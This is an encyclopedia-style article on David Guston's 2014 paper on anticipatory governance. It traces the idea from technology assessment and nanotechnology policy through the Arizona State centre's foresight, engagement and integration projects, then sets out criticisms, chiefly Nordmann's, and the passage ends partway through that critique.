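# David H. Guston's "Understanding 'Anticipatory Governance'" (2014)

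## The article and its origins in nanotechnology policy, 2000 to 2010

*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) is an article by the political scientist David H. Guston in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. It appeared online on 15 November 2013 and in print in April 2014 (volume 44, pages 218 to 242). Guston defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The article's main case is nanotechnology, the study and engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

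Timing is central to the definition. A technology is easiest to change before factories, laws and habits have formed around it, but at that stage hardly anyone can say what it will do. Guston proposes building three capacities, which he calls foresight, engagement and integration, and using them together. When the article appeared, he had spent eight years directing a research centre with that purpose, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU). The abstract lists an early history of American nanotechnology policy and a genealogy of the term, followed by replies to critics. Both histories go back to an older practice, technology assessment, and to the closing of the federal office that carried it out.

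### Technology assessment and the arrival of nanotechnology

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, to inform decisions about it. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) trace its beginnings in the US government to 1937, when a Cabinet-level committee and a House committee both called for ways to consider the economic and social implications of technical progress. (Daniel Sarewitz was a science policy scholar at Columbia University at the time of the paper.) A social movement took up the demand in the 1960s, and Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1974 until Congress eliminated it in 1995. Under its charter, the office was to provide "early indications" of a technology's probable benefits and harms. Guston worked there as an intern in the summer of 1987.

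Guston and Sarewitz proposed something other than a new office for Congress, though they did not argue against one. In both the United States and Europe, technology assessment had become the work of bodies that advised national legislatures. These bodies often could not begin a study without a political trigger, and they were separate from the laboratories where the technology was being developed. In effect, they told society how to respond to whatever science produced. With the American office gone, Guston and Sarewitz saw a chance to spread assessment widely through society and to free it from the routine of expert panels, reports and congressional hearings. The 2014 article keeps that ambition when it defines anticipatory governance as a capacity that extends through society.

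The Clinton administration created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate and promote federal research in the field, and the government put more than $400 million into it for the 2001 fiscal year. Researchers hoped for targeted drug delivery, ultra-strong materials, better energy storage and sensors that could detect a single molecule. Officials spoke of sweeping benefits, while the technology entrepreneur Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating technologies could bring disaster. Guston and Sarewitz judged the official rhetoric as immoderate as Joy's. They also saw nanotechnology as a chance to try their approach, because the funding was already large and the applications were still mostly ideas.

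### Real-time technology assessment

They proposed that social scientists work beside natural scientists and engineers from the start of the research, an approach they called real-time technology assessment. It most resembled constructive technology assessment, which Dutch scholars and officials developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The Dutch approach feeds its results back into design, so that social concerns become design criteria before the technology is too entrenched to change. Its practitioners map the people and technical trends involved, run early, controlled experiments with the technology, and bring innovators into dialogue with the public.

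Guston and Sarewitz kept the mapping and the dialogue but replaced the experiments with opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios, because their assessors would work inside the process of creating knowledge. They added surveys and analysis of media coverage to track continuously what people know, believe and value as an innovation develops. They also wanted to use history as well as imagined futures, arguing that a new technology is easier to understand, and if necessary to modify, when people can see what came before it.

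The method's four components are meant to run at the same time and support one another. One of the paper's examples is research toward artificial cells that would live independently on sunlight and might be used in drug delivery, chemical processing, pollution clean-up and computing.

In the first component, analogical case studies, researchers look for useful precedents. Artificial cells could be the latest in a line of medical implants that includes prosthetics and transplanted organs. They could also be part of a trend toward combining the natural and the artificial, in which case genetically modified organisms are the better guide. The choice of precedent matters because the public had reacted differently to genetic modification in medicine and in agriculture. Guston and Sarewitz warn against simple extrapolation from such cases and want to use them to develop hypotheses and a list of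 things to watch.

Research program mapping then identifies who is doing what research. Assessors look for trends in publications, interview researchers, and ask the people who appear on the resulting maps to critique them. A bibliometric profile of nanotechnology from 1995 had already found many kinds of researchers with little exchange between them. Communication and early warning tracks media coverage and public attitudes, including feelings such as fear, to identify objections that could stop a technology late in its development. The paper illustrates this with another proposed invention, tiny porous crystals that would float in polluted air and trap contaminants. People worried about air pollution might welcome the crystals, then ask what happens to anyone who breathes them in.

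The last component, technology assessment and choice, connects the other three to decisions in the laboratory. Guston and Sarewitz set out a protocol for it in general terms and only name artificial cells as a suitable case. In a hypothetical run, assessors pick a laboratory from their maps, read its publications and interview its staff. With the staff's help, they write a scenario, S, for where the research may lead, such as artificial cells that live freely in contaminated soil and break down the waste. They then bring the scientists together with lay people. Some of the lay people object to releasing anything that feeds itself and might spread, and others care more about medical uses. The discussion produces two more scenarios. In S′ the cells work only inside sealed tanks, and in S″ the laboratory turns to drug delivery.

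The scientists take S′ and S″ back to their colleagues. They may ask different research questions, choose a different application or look for different customers. The lay participants learn about the research and its possible uses. Both groups use interviews, web surveys or diaries to record what they do, and the assessors document whether S′ or S″ emerges in place of S.

Guston and Sarewitz draw from this the testable hypothesis that deliberation with the public will lead researchers to set priorities that strengthen desirable effects and reduce undesirable ones. The protocol could detect a change of direction, but it is less able to show that the meetings caused it, because laboratories revise their plans for many reasons and the design includes no comparison laboratory without the meetings. The diaries and interviews would help, but they record only what participants believe influenced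 them.

Guston and Sarewitz acknowledged several practical obstacles. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment, so they recommended pilot projects. They doubted that people would turn up to discuss products that did not exist, and suggested choosing topics close to existing controversies, marketing the discussions well and perhaps paying participants. Funding was also a difficulty. They knew of no American research programme with an assessment component of this kind, and proposed setting aside a small percentage of a programme's budget, as federal science initiatives already did for research on ethical, legal and social implications.

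### The 2003 Act and the Arizona centre

Congress soon gave the idea a legal footing. In 2003 it passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology R&D Act, which President George W. Bush signed and which authorised the initiative begun under Clinton. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, picks out four provisions on society:

- The Act establishes a research programme on the societal dimensions of nanotechnology.
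- It requires the large nanoscale research centres of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, to address societal implications.
- It requires the integration of societal concerns into nanoscale research.
- It requires regular public input into decisions about that research.

Some of the statute's clauses are firmer than others. Integration is to happen "insofar as possible", a phrase Guston (2012) quotes in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*. The clause on public input is more concrete and mentions citizens' panels and consensus conferences, in which lay people study a technical question and reach a common judgement. Viseu, who spent three years as the in-house social scientist at a nanotechnology facility at Cornell University, points out that the law does not specify how to define, manage or pay for integrated research.

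Viseu also reads the policy's motives less generously than Guston does. The Human Genome Project had set a precedent with its programme on ethical, legal and social implications, which critics said lacked independence and power. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two architects of the nanotechnology initiative, wrote in 2001 that social scientists could help to maximise the benefits of nanotechnology while lowering the risk of "debilitating public controversies". Viseu interprets this as giving social scientists the job of protecting the field from disturbance. Viseu's evidence comes largely from one job and from colleagues in similar jobs, but the passage by Roco and Bainbridge supports this interpretation of the founders' expectations. The Act provided a role for social scientists but did not settle whether they were meant to change the research or help it gain public acceptance.

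In 2004, the National Science Foundation called for proposals for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Arizona State University built its bid around the Act's language on public engagement and integration. The foundation had planned to fund one centre at about $13 million but split the award, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. Guston directed the Arizona centre from its opening in October 2005 until September 2016.

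CNS-ASU received less than half of the money it had asked for, so it dropped two of its four planned research themes: environmental health and safety, and equity and political economy. During its first five years, it brought back a theme on equity to replace one on freedom, privacy and security. Renewed funding brought the combined budget of the two centres to roughly $25 million over ten years. Even so, Guston noted in 2012 that social science and ethics made up less than one percent of federal spending on nanotechnology.

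The centre took its methods from real-time technology assessment, with some rearrangement. One programme analysed publications and patents, much like the mapping component in the 2002 paper. Another surveyed the public and scientists, and a third developed scenarios and held public deliberations. The fourth, called Reflexivity and Integration, studied whether working with social scientists changed how laboratory researchers thought and acted. Reflexivity here means the ability of researchers and institutions to notice and question the assumptions and choices in their own work. The centre's design had no separate programme for historical case studies, which had been a full component in the 2002 paper.

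### Where the term came from

Guston and Sarewitz do use the words "anticipatory governance" in their 2002 paper, when explaining why earlier technology assessment had only offered advice on the consequences of new technologies. They attribute this to what they call a central truth about technological change, that it is "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Here the term means governing on the basis of a forecast.

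The rest of the paper argues that societies routinely manage without forecasts. Nobody can say far in advance where a hurricane will strike, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The Federal Reserve changes interest rates in small steps and watches the result. Such decisions depend on close monitoring and a readiness to correct course, which real-time technology assessment was supposed to bring to research. All the ingredients of the later idea were therefore present in 2002, but the authors used the label for the approach they rejected.

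Within a few years the label had moved to the new centre, CNS-ASU. nanoHUB's *Toward Anticipatory Governance*, the abstract of a talk about the centre at Northwestern University, presents anticipatory governance as one of the centre's two aims, alongside reflexivity, and defines it as the ability of stakeholders and lay people to prepare for issues before they take shape in particular technologies. Guston's curriculum vitae lists a 2007 book chapter on the centre and "the Prospects for Anticipatory Governance". The fuller academic statement was *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008), a chapter in the third edition of a standard handbook of science and technology studies. Guston was one of its four authors, and its subtitle names foresight, engagement and integration. According to Guston's 2010 article, the chapter argued that the three cannot be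 built separately and took the word "ensemble" for their joint performance from earlier work on large research enterprises.

By November 2010 the definition was almost final. In the *Journal of the Korean Vacuum Society*, Guston describes a capacity extended throughout society to act on a variety of inputs and manage emerging technologies while management is still possible. The 2014 version adds little beyond "broad-based", a word Guston had already used in the sentences leading up to the 2010 definition. The larger change came between the Northwestern talk and the Korean article, when Guston replaced "prepare" with "manage". This is a stronger claim, because people can prepare for a technology they cannot influence.

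In his 2010 article, Guston also notes that the phrase "anticipatory governance" hardly appears in the literature before 2001, citing a chapter he wrote with Risto Karinen, also published in 2010. He identifies a likely forerunner in "anticipatory democracy", from Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), which argued that rapid technological change was leaving people disoriented and alienated. Bezold (2010), in *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures*, quotes Toffler's simplest definition of anticipatory democracy, "a process for combining citizen participation with future consciousness". In 2010 Guston considered anticipatory governance and anticipatory democracy not radically different.

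Guston later revised that verdict. In *The Muddled Legacy of Alvin Toffler*, an essay Zócalo Public Square published after Toffler's death, he objects that by "anticipatory" Toffler meant long-term forecasting, especially with the computer models of economic and demographic trends that were coming into fashion around 1970. In Guston's account, Toffler had misdiagnosed future shock and prescribed the wrong remedy. The later judgement fits Guston's own position better, because CNS-ASU shared Toffler's wish to involve the public early but had built its programme to work without forecasts.

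Guston claims an earlier source for the idea that social and natural scientists should collaborate, but the attribution changes between publications. The source is a sentence urging capable social scientists to work "hand in hand" with natural scientists to solve problems early and prevent many others. The 2002 paper attributes it to *Science and Public Policy*, a 1947 report by the economist John Steelman, and adds in a note that Steelman took it from a National Research Council report. The 2010 and 2012 articles attribute it to the biophysicist Detlev Bronk, who supposedly said it to Congress in 1945 in support of a national science foundation. They cite an article that Bronk published in *Science* thirty years later.

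Bronk did testify that autumn, on 24 October, but the sentence does not appear in the statement or the senators' questions printed in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Hearings on Science Legislation* (1945). Bronk spoke chiefly about support for basic biology and the freedom of scientists to choose their own problems. The nearest passage praises wartime cooperation between biologists and physicists. The 2010 article also calls Bronk president of Johns Hopkins University at the time, but the hearing record shows that Bronk was then director of a research foundation at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2012 article places the Hopkins presidency later. It is still unclear who said the sentence first. Bronk may have used the words on another occasion, and the council's report may have taken them from Bronk, in which case both credits would be right.

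## How foresight, engagement and integration were tried, 2005 to 2013

CNS-ASU tried foresight, engagement and integration in separate projects and also looked for ways to combine them. Most of the published results come from people who helped run the projects. The closest to an outside evaluation is a study of the centre's national citizens' forum, but one of its three authors had worked on the event with Arizona State funding.

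### Foresight

Foresight means working out several plausible futures for people to deliberate about. Guston calls this anticipation and distinguishes it from prediction. He traces "anticipation" to Latin roots meaning "beforehand" and "to take into possession", and relates it to "capacity".

The centre's main foresight project, NanoFutures, produced short descriptions of imaginary products, which the team called scenes. Selin describes the procedure from inside the centre in *Negotiating Plausibility*. A team from several disciplines collected claims from research papers, popular science and science fiction, and turned them into ten technical descriptions written like sales literature. One scene advertised a brain chip that feeds in data while its owner rests, and another advertised a system that sequences the DNA in a city's sewage to screen the population. The writers left out politics,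 economics and ethics so that readers would raise their own concerns.

Scientists and engineers at Arizona State then checked whether each product in the scenes was technically possible, whether there was a better way to achieve it and what research it would require. They also suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech used to search a database of publications for related work already under way. In May 2008 the centre put the scenes on a website where scientists, policy specialists, campaigners and university alumni could criticise them and add the missing social detail.

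Some scenes passed easily, such as the sewage system, which a senior scientist and his laboratory approved at once. The brain chip became a network of chips because researchers did not know where in the brain memory operates. The team dropped a scene about tattoos that magnets could rearrange under the skin after an engineer showed with equations that the magnet would pull the ink out of the tissue. The engineer then used the same effect to design a removable tattoo, which the team judged plausible.

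Finding scientists to do the checking was hard. A mass mailing and hand-delivered copies brought little response, and most of those who eventually took part already knew the centre or had experience of science policy. So although the checkers were competent on the physics, they were unusually friendly to the project. Selin concedes that the process may look scientifically deficient, but compares it with the usual alternative, in which a lone expert predicts how more funding for their own field would benefit society.

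Like Guston and Sarewitz, Selin held that nobody can reliably predict the course of a new technology, so the centre judged its scenes by plausibility instead of probability. Specialists cannot confirm a scene about a product that does not exist, but they can test whether it contradicts what they know. In the workshops, they often began by objecting that nobody was doing such work. The facilitator would then ask whether the device would work if one technical problem were solved, and the discussion moved on to the next problem. Plausible came to mean roughly feasible, credible or defensible. This test can rule out a scene that breaks the laws of physics, but it does not rank the rest.

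Guston reports that the work on NanoFutures showed how little scholars had done to define plausibility. The centre responded with an international workshop in November 2009 and a continuing collaboration with the University of Oxford. He tentatively concluded that plausibility might complement probability, or even replace it, when people compare several visions of the future.

The centre also held three formal scenario workshops. One was with a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. Another helped an energy research group preparing to compete for funds to turn sunlight into liquid fuel. In the third, the centre's own staff imagined futures in which anticipatory governance played different roles. According to Guston, all three gave the researchers strategic guidance, and the diagnostics workshop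 led the laboratory to change the focus of its research. Such a change was a stated aim of real-time technology assessment in 2002. However, Guston does not say what the researchers changed, and the workshop report he cites is the centre's own.

### Engagement

Guston uses "engagement" to mean a two-way exchange between researchers and the public that helps each side understand the other's values and goals. The centre's smaller activities included a monthly science café in Phoenix, where a natural scientist and a social scientist or humanist opened a discussion with an audience of 40 to 50 people. The centre also supplied material on social issues for nanotechnology kits that went to more than 300 science museums.

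Its largest experiment was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference to a country too large for all participants to meet in one place (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*). University teams in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin recruited local panels through newspaper and internet advertisements. Participants received a 61-page briefing and filled in a questionnaire. They met face to face for a weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with the other sites and a group of experts, and met again for a final weekend. Each panel then wrote its own recommendations, and the participants answered the questionnaire again.

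The published head counts differ because people dropped out. Hamlett and colleagues give 74 participants. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, report that 86 people took part and 74 stayed to the end. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, counts 89 people selected and 85 at the first meeting, and uses no more than 73 in most comparisons of individual answers. The panels were fairly close to the national population in sex, race and age, but not in politics or education. Republicans made up 9% of the panellists, compared with 27% of the country, and 31% of the panellists had attended graduate school, compared with 9% nationally.

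All six panels doubted that existing regulation was effective and asked for more public information. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, and five wanted research on treating disease to come first. The questionnaires recorded how views changed over the month, as Hamlett and colleagues report:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks | 82% | 66% |
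| Chose "benefits exceed risks" on a separate question | 23% | 46% |
| Chose "risks exceed benefits" on that question | 6% | 28% |
| Had no opinion on that question | 55% | 3% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Average correct answers to six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Preferred to deliberate face to face | 33% | 70% |

North Carolina State University publicized the fall from 82% to 66% in a press release, *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, which said that educating people about such technologies makes them more "worried and cautious". But on the separate question, the share who thought benefits exceeded risks doubled. The two results probably differ because more than half the participants began with no opinion on the separate question, then divided between optimism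 and concern. Cobb found no statistically significant net change on that question. Participants did distinguish more sharply between particular inventions. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%, while opposition to implants that send information from one brain to another rose from 30% to 51%.

Cobb, a political scientist at North Carolina State University and one of the organisers, also tested two common fears about group discussion, that people give in to the majority and that they learn nothing. If people had given in to the majority, each panel should have moved further toward the side it started on, and its members' opinions should have converged. This rarely happened on the questions Cobb examined. To measure learning, Cobb used a scale from −6 to 12 that gave extra credit for confident correct answers and deducted points for confident mistakes. The average score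 rose from 3.7 to 9.0. But knowledge scores did not explain who changed their minds, so Cobb could not show that the facts in the test caused the changes in opinion.

Cobb's design also had no comparison group that read the briefing without deliberating, so it left open whether a less demanding method would have worked as well. This matters because participants had to commit two full weekends and 18 hours online, and read a long briefing, for $500. Guston accepted that concerns about these demands and the online sessions were reasonable, but still judged the forum a sound basis for future deliberations.

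The criticism of the online sessions is more damaging. Powell and colleagues interviewed all 14 Madison participants and could analyse 13 of the recordings. All 13 had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but only five said the same of the online sessions without qualification. Because so many people were logged on, the organisers let only one subgroup write at a time. One participant said that nobody could dominate because there was no conversation.

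The moderators also ruled out discussion of environmental, health and safety risks, which participants at nearly every site wanted to raise. In two of the early sessions, panellists posted more than 40 comments or questions about these risks, including what happens to nanomaterials in waste and how factory workers might inhale or absorb them. Moderators repeatedly told them that these matters were off topic because the forum, though meant to reveal public concerns, had been limited in advance to human enhancement. A Native American panellist from the Arizona site asked how tribes could be heard if pollution ruined the land on which they grow traditional medicines. She gave up after several attempts to explain.

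Powell and Colin observed the forum independently, while Delborne helped run the Madison site and interview its participants. Madison's panel was better educated than the others and more positive about the technologies, so its views may not represent those of the other five. The evidence on the quality of the online sessions is broader, because it includes transcripts from every site and the organisers' own survey, which recorded the swing toward meeting in person.

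Few of the Madison participants expected the forum to influence anyone. Only one of the 13 said plainly that the report would have an impact, and another felt the group was "more of an experiment than anything else". In Denmark, the parliament's technology board passes a panel's recommendations to legislators, but the American organisers had promised only to circulate the reports as widely as they could. Some of the organisers later briefed a congressional caucus on nanotechnology. Across all six sites, Cobb found that participants felt more capable of taking part in politics after the forum but slightly less able to affect what government does. Cobb attributed this decline to the lack of a connection with policy makers and warned that it could undermine the confidence that deliberation builds.

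### Integration

Integration is close collaboration between the scientists and engineers who make a technology and scholars from the social sciences or humanities. The centre's best-documented attempt was the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, or STIR. Its core group was ten doctoral students from nine universities, who each joined two comparable laboratories in different places, for a total of twenty studies on three continents (Fisher and Guston 2012, *STIR*). Erik Fisher, who led the project, had developed the method during an earlier 33-month laboratory study and wanted to know whether a shorter version would work elsewhere.

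Fisher calls the method midstream modulation. "Midstream" is the stage when researchers do the work, after the decision to fund it and before products reach the public, and "modulation" is a change in the course of that work. The visiting student regularly asks a researcher to describe a current decision, the considerations behind it and the alternatives available. The researcher might already be considering cost or the quality of a result, and the conversation may add environmental or ethical considerations. With these in mind, the researcher can notice new alternatives and may decide differently. The student reports observations to the laboratory and continues to record what happens.

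Bastien Miorin, an associated student outside the core group of ten, discussed waste disposal with a researcher in an American environmental engineering laboratory. The researcher at first called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might worry about how the laboratory threw away its nanomaterials. Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal waste and called a meeting on whether the laboratory should treat them as hazardous, but the meeting did not settle the question. He concluded that such discussions were useful even without an answer, because they could reveal gaps in policy that only laboratory researchers would notice.

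Other cases involved smaller changes. A laboratory director told one student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, at the end of an exercise, a member of the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston regard such recognition as a first step toward changing practice. In another laboratory, a presentation by Daan Schuurbiers, one of the ten students, started an argument about safety, and several researchers went back to wearing lab coats. A year and a half after Schuurbiers's second study, the director of that laboratory said that only some changes had lasted, and that they were the ones connected with what a graduate student already wanted to achieve.

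These cases show that an outsider can affect decisions in a laboratory without taking control of the research. It is harder to establish how often this happens and whether society benefits. The students who held the conversations also documented their effects, and the laboratories had agreed to host them. The return to lab coats improved safety, but it is a much smaller change than steering an emerging technology.

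Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) later reviewed the centre's work as a whole in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*. They set out to assess the merits of social science that produces its own knowledge and also tries to make researchers more reflexive and more responsive to public values. They describe the ultimate product of such work as "more socially robust research systems". Guston and Fisher are among the five authors, so the review is the centre's assessment of itself and cannot serve as independent confirmation.

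### The ensemble and the Phoenix project

Guston argues for carrying out foresight, engagement and integration together, as an ensemble, because in practice each relies on another. Members of the public need some picture of the future before they can discuss a technology that hardly exists, and foresight supplies it. Scenario writers need scientists' cooperation, which integration builds. Social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public values, which they can learn through engagement.

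The citizens' forum was a partial ensemble of the three activities, because its briefing included NanoFutures scenes that scientists had already checked. It also showed how a weakness in one activity can carry over to another. Selin had warned that talk of the distant future could push aside present problems such as toxicity and unequal access. At the forum, some panellists complained that the briefing mixed existing technology with remote speculation, and moderators deflected their questions about nanotechnology products already on sale. A more open agenda might have avoided this, but the centre could not avoid it simply by performing all three activities.

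Guston's clearest example of an ensemble comes from outside the laboratory. Two researchers from the centre worked with Phoenix's planning department through a graduate course called "Anticipatory Governance for Sustainability". They developed scenarios for the city's growth (foresight) and consulted residents neighbourhood by neighbourhood (engagement). They also brought knowledge of emerging nanotechnologies into discussions of the long-term plan that state law requires Phoenix to prepare. Because the planners had a decision to make, the project had the connection with government that the national forum lacked.

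Guston reports that the students gained experience, the planning department received much-needed help, and both sides built relationships for later research. He does not say whether the plan changed. The integration was also looser than in the laboratory studies, because the partners were city planners rather than the scientists developing the technology. The Phoenix work is good evidence that a public body could use the three capacities together, but weaker evidence that using them redirects a technology.

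### Four obstacles

By 2010 Guston had identified four obstacles to wider use. The methods were still unrefined. The centre had researched and demonstrated them but had not put them into full operation. The concept of plausibility needed better theory, and no institution had offered to run a national citizens' forum aimed at influencing policy.

Money was another obstacle, because an ensemble needs staff, training and projects on a large scale for many years. The federal programme funding the two American centres was due to end. Guston thought no other country had reached the necessary scale, despite fairly generous funding for social research in northern and western Europe.

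The people involved would also have to change their attitudes. They would need to treat foresight as open-ended rather than predictive, and consult the public to communicate, not merely to secure acceptance. Scientists and social scientists would have to work as equal partners. Guston expected these changes of policy makers and the public as well as researchers.

The remaining obstacle was the lack of incentives, and of political coalitions to put them in place. Guston took hope from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which encouraged American universities to commercialise their research. Some academics had disliked the idea, but the prospect of income from patent licences helped to change how universities behaved. However, Guston had yet to identify a comparable reward for a laboratory that lets a social scientist question its decisions.

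## What the 2014 article argues and how its critics answer

The obstacles Guston listed in 2010 were mostly practical. In the 2014 article, he addresses objections that funding and willing institutions would not resolve. This account of his argument is based on the article's abstract and on related writings by Guston and others.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Guston defines anticipatory governance as a "capacity", something that people and institutions are able to do. A legislature cannot close a capacity the way Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and a capacity, unlike a rule, is not limited to the cases its drafters had in mind. However, nobody in particular has a duty to use it.

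Guston wants the capacity "extended through society", so that laboratories, city planners, museums and members of the public share in it. In *Anticipatory Governance*, the slides for a conference talk in Tempe, Guston (2011) argued that citizens should have anticipatory, engaged and integrated experiences with emerging technologies, just as scientists do. The capacity should also "act on a variety of inputs", which at CNS-ASU included scenarios, opinion surveys, maps of research and conversations in laboratories. In 2010 Guston presented this mixture as a way to take the study of nanotechnology and society beyond its usual concern with risk. The definition covers "emerging knowledge-based technologies" in general, including nanotechnology.

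The definition uses the verb "manage", but the abstract of *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* describes a gentler effect, in which foresight, engagement and integration encourage scientists, engineers, policy makers and others to reflect on their roles in new technologies. Such reflection may lead to management, but researchers can also reflect on their roles without changing what they do.

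The closing phrase, "while such management is still possible", raises what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in a 1980 book. *A forensics of wishing* (Nordmann 2010) quotes the passage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is plain, the economy and daily life depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. A laboratory can abandon a material after one meeting, but a government that wants it withdrawn ten years later has to deal with factories, suppliers and customers.

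Guston's definition calls for managing technologies early, when people know least about their effects. As Nordmann points out, Collingridge did not expect to escape the dilemma by predicting the future, and favoured continuing control. Guston and Sarewitz similarly recommended small decisions and close monitoring in 2002.

Guston uses "governance" to mean more than the actions of public authorities. He thinks two positions, "doing" and "banning", often dominate debate about new technologies, and he wants to draw attention to the options between them. He illustrates "doing" with a slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair: "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts". "Banning" stands for the calls to halt nanotechnology research, and Guston's slides name two campaign groups that made them, the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth. The options between the two include licences,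 liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, safety tests and codes of conduct, as well as public education, protest and the decisions researchers make in the laboratory.

This is a little unfair to the campaigners, because by Guston's own description many of them wanted a halt only until researchers had met health and environmental safety conditions. Such a pause is closer to a licence than to a ban. The list also leaves open who should choose among the instruments, and several of these, including treaties and liability law, still need a government.

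### Anticipation without prediction

Guston uses "anticipatory" to describe becoming able to deal with an event beforehand, whether or not people can say when it will come. He prefers to trace "anticipate" to the Latin *ante* and *capere*, taking into possession beforehand, and denies that it is a synonym for "predict", "expect" or "foresee".

The hurricane example from the 2002 paper illustrates this. A coastal city does not need to know the date or track of any storm to require stronger roofs in its building code, keep houses off the most exposed land and plan an evacuation.

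But the city does rely on other knowledge. Its engineers know what hurricanes are and what high winds do to a roof. Its residents also agree on the aim; Guston and Sarewitz observe that Americans have something of a consensus that natural disasters are bad. With a new technology, there may be no comparable record and no agreement about what would count as harm. The example shows that preparation does not require prediction, but it is less helpful for things that have no precedent.

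In the University of Nottingham blog post *Anticipation and prediction*, Nerlich (2014) looked up "anticipation" and related words in historical dictionaries. The *Oxford English Dictionary* supports Guston's etymology. An early sense of "anticipation" was taking something into possession beforehand, including spending money before it is available. Nerlich nevertheless concluded that the meanings of anticipation, prediction, foresight and vision overlap. The dictionary's first definition of "foresight" is the act of foreseeing what must happen, which is awkward for Guston, who denies that anticipation means foreseeing but calls one of his three capacities foresight. Word histories cannot decide whether anticipation differs from prediction, because that depends on what people do with the scenarios.

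### Three criticisms

In the 2014 article, Guston answers critics who doubted anticipatory governance because of its closeness to nanotechnology, the public and technoscience. The abstract does not name these critics. In it, he accepts that nanotechnology is a "relatively indistinct" object and that the public remains almost wholly naive about it, but he qualifies the charge of complicity with technoscience with the word "allegedly".

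If nobody can say what nanotechnology includes, it is hard to say what anticipatory governance would govern. Nordmann approached this problem by comparing Europe with the United States. He would expect them to take different approaches to nuclear power, but would be surprised if they defined physics differently. He suggested that they might, however, define nanotechnology differently.

Guston had noticed something similar in 2010, when the nanotechnology products on sale showed little of the revolutionary potential used to justify most of the investment. His remedy was to discuss concrete cases. A NanoFutures scene describes a single device, and readers can judge it without agreeing on what counts as nanotechnology. This is a reasonable answer for a public discussion, but it does not help a funding agency or regulator that must decide which projects belong in a nanotechnology programme.

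One criticism is that people who know almost nothing about a technology may have no considered views on it to consult. The best evidence in Guston's favour is the National Citizens' Technology Forum, from which he concluded in 2010 that a "representative selection" of lay citizens could reach discerning judgements about technologies still in development. "Representative" is too strong, given the panels' politics and education. The forum also doesn't answer much of the criticism, since it took a month of paid effort to inform a few dozen people and everyone else remained as uninformed as before. A capacity that extends through society would have to reach far more people.

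Nordmann made a version of the complicity charge in *A forensics of wishing*. He argues that people can influence only the present. Technology assessors who treat the control dilemma as a problem to be solved are looking for a moment when they know enough about remote outcomes to adjust them in advance. In his view, this ambition to control the future is the ambition of technoscience itself. By "technoscience" he means research that does not try to separate describing the world from intervening in it, as when a pharmacology laboratory makes a chemical that widens arteries. Assessors who share this ambition lose their critical distance, and they may make far-fetched schemes more credible by studying them. He grants that people create the conditions for the future, but denies that this amounts to steering it.

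Later critics have made related arguments against responsible innovation, the wider movement that asks innovators to anticipate effects, reflect, include the public and respond. *The new spirit of technoscience* (Doezema and Frahm, 2023) places the movement within a larger shift in which governments and researchers look for a "social fix" for innovation.

Guston answers the complicity charge in the article's conclusion by arguing that new venues can amplify the "still, small voices" of people who previously had no chance to offer constructive visions of the future. Nerlich reads the article as a case for constructing such visions more democratically. Promoters of a technology publish their visions anyway, so declining to construct visions would leave that work to them.

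Guston concludes modestly that these activities may not be a complete solution but can contribute to "bending the long arc of technoscience" toward humane ends. This weakens the charge of hubris, because he is claiming much less than control. He had been bolder in 2012, when he called the three capacities the best chance of not blundering into synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering "as we blundered into the atomic age". He does not address CNS-ASU's dependence on money from the programme whose technology it was assessing in either statement. That funding gave CNS-ASU access to laboratories and also a stake in nanotechnology's importance.

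### Nordmann's objection to anticipation

Nordmann criticised this kind of work before he turned to anticipatory governance. In 2007 he objected to ethicists whose arguments start from a remote possibility and end with an urgent problem. For example, an ethicist might argue that if scientists could connect brains to machines, then machines that read minds would threaten privacy, and so treat a hypothetical threat as a real one. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, notes that Guston addressed this critique in a 2013 book chapter and again in the 2014 article.

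In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, also published in 2014, Nordmann extended the attack to anticipatory governance. He cites Guston's work from 2002 to 2013 but not *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, so the paper is not a reply to it. Nordmann agrees that it is always good to be prepared, but denies that preparation requires knowledge of what might be the case in the future, "no matter how tentative or qualified".

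Nordmann's argument depends on two senses of "future". In the trivial sense, the future is the world we already know, extended in time. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers expect a child to run after a ball. They can prepare because versions of these events have happened before. Nordmann puts rising sea levels in the same class because they continue a present trend. The hurricanes in the 2002 paper would belong there too.

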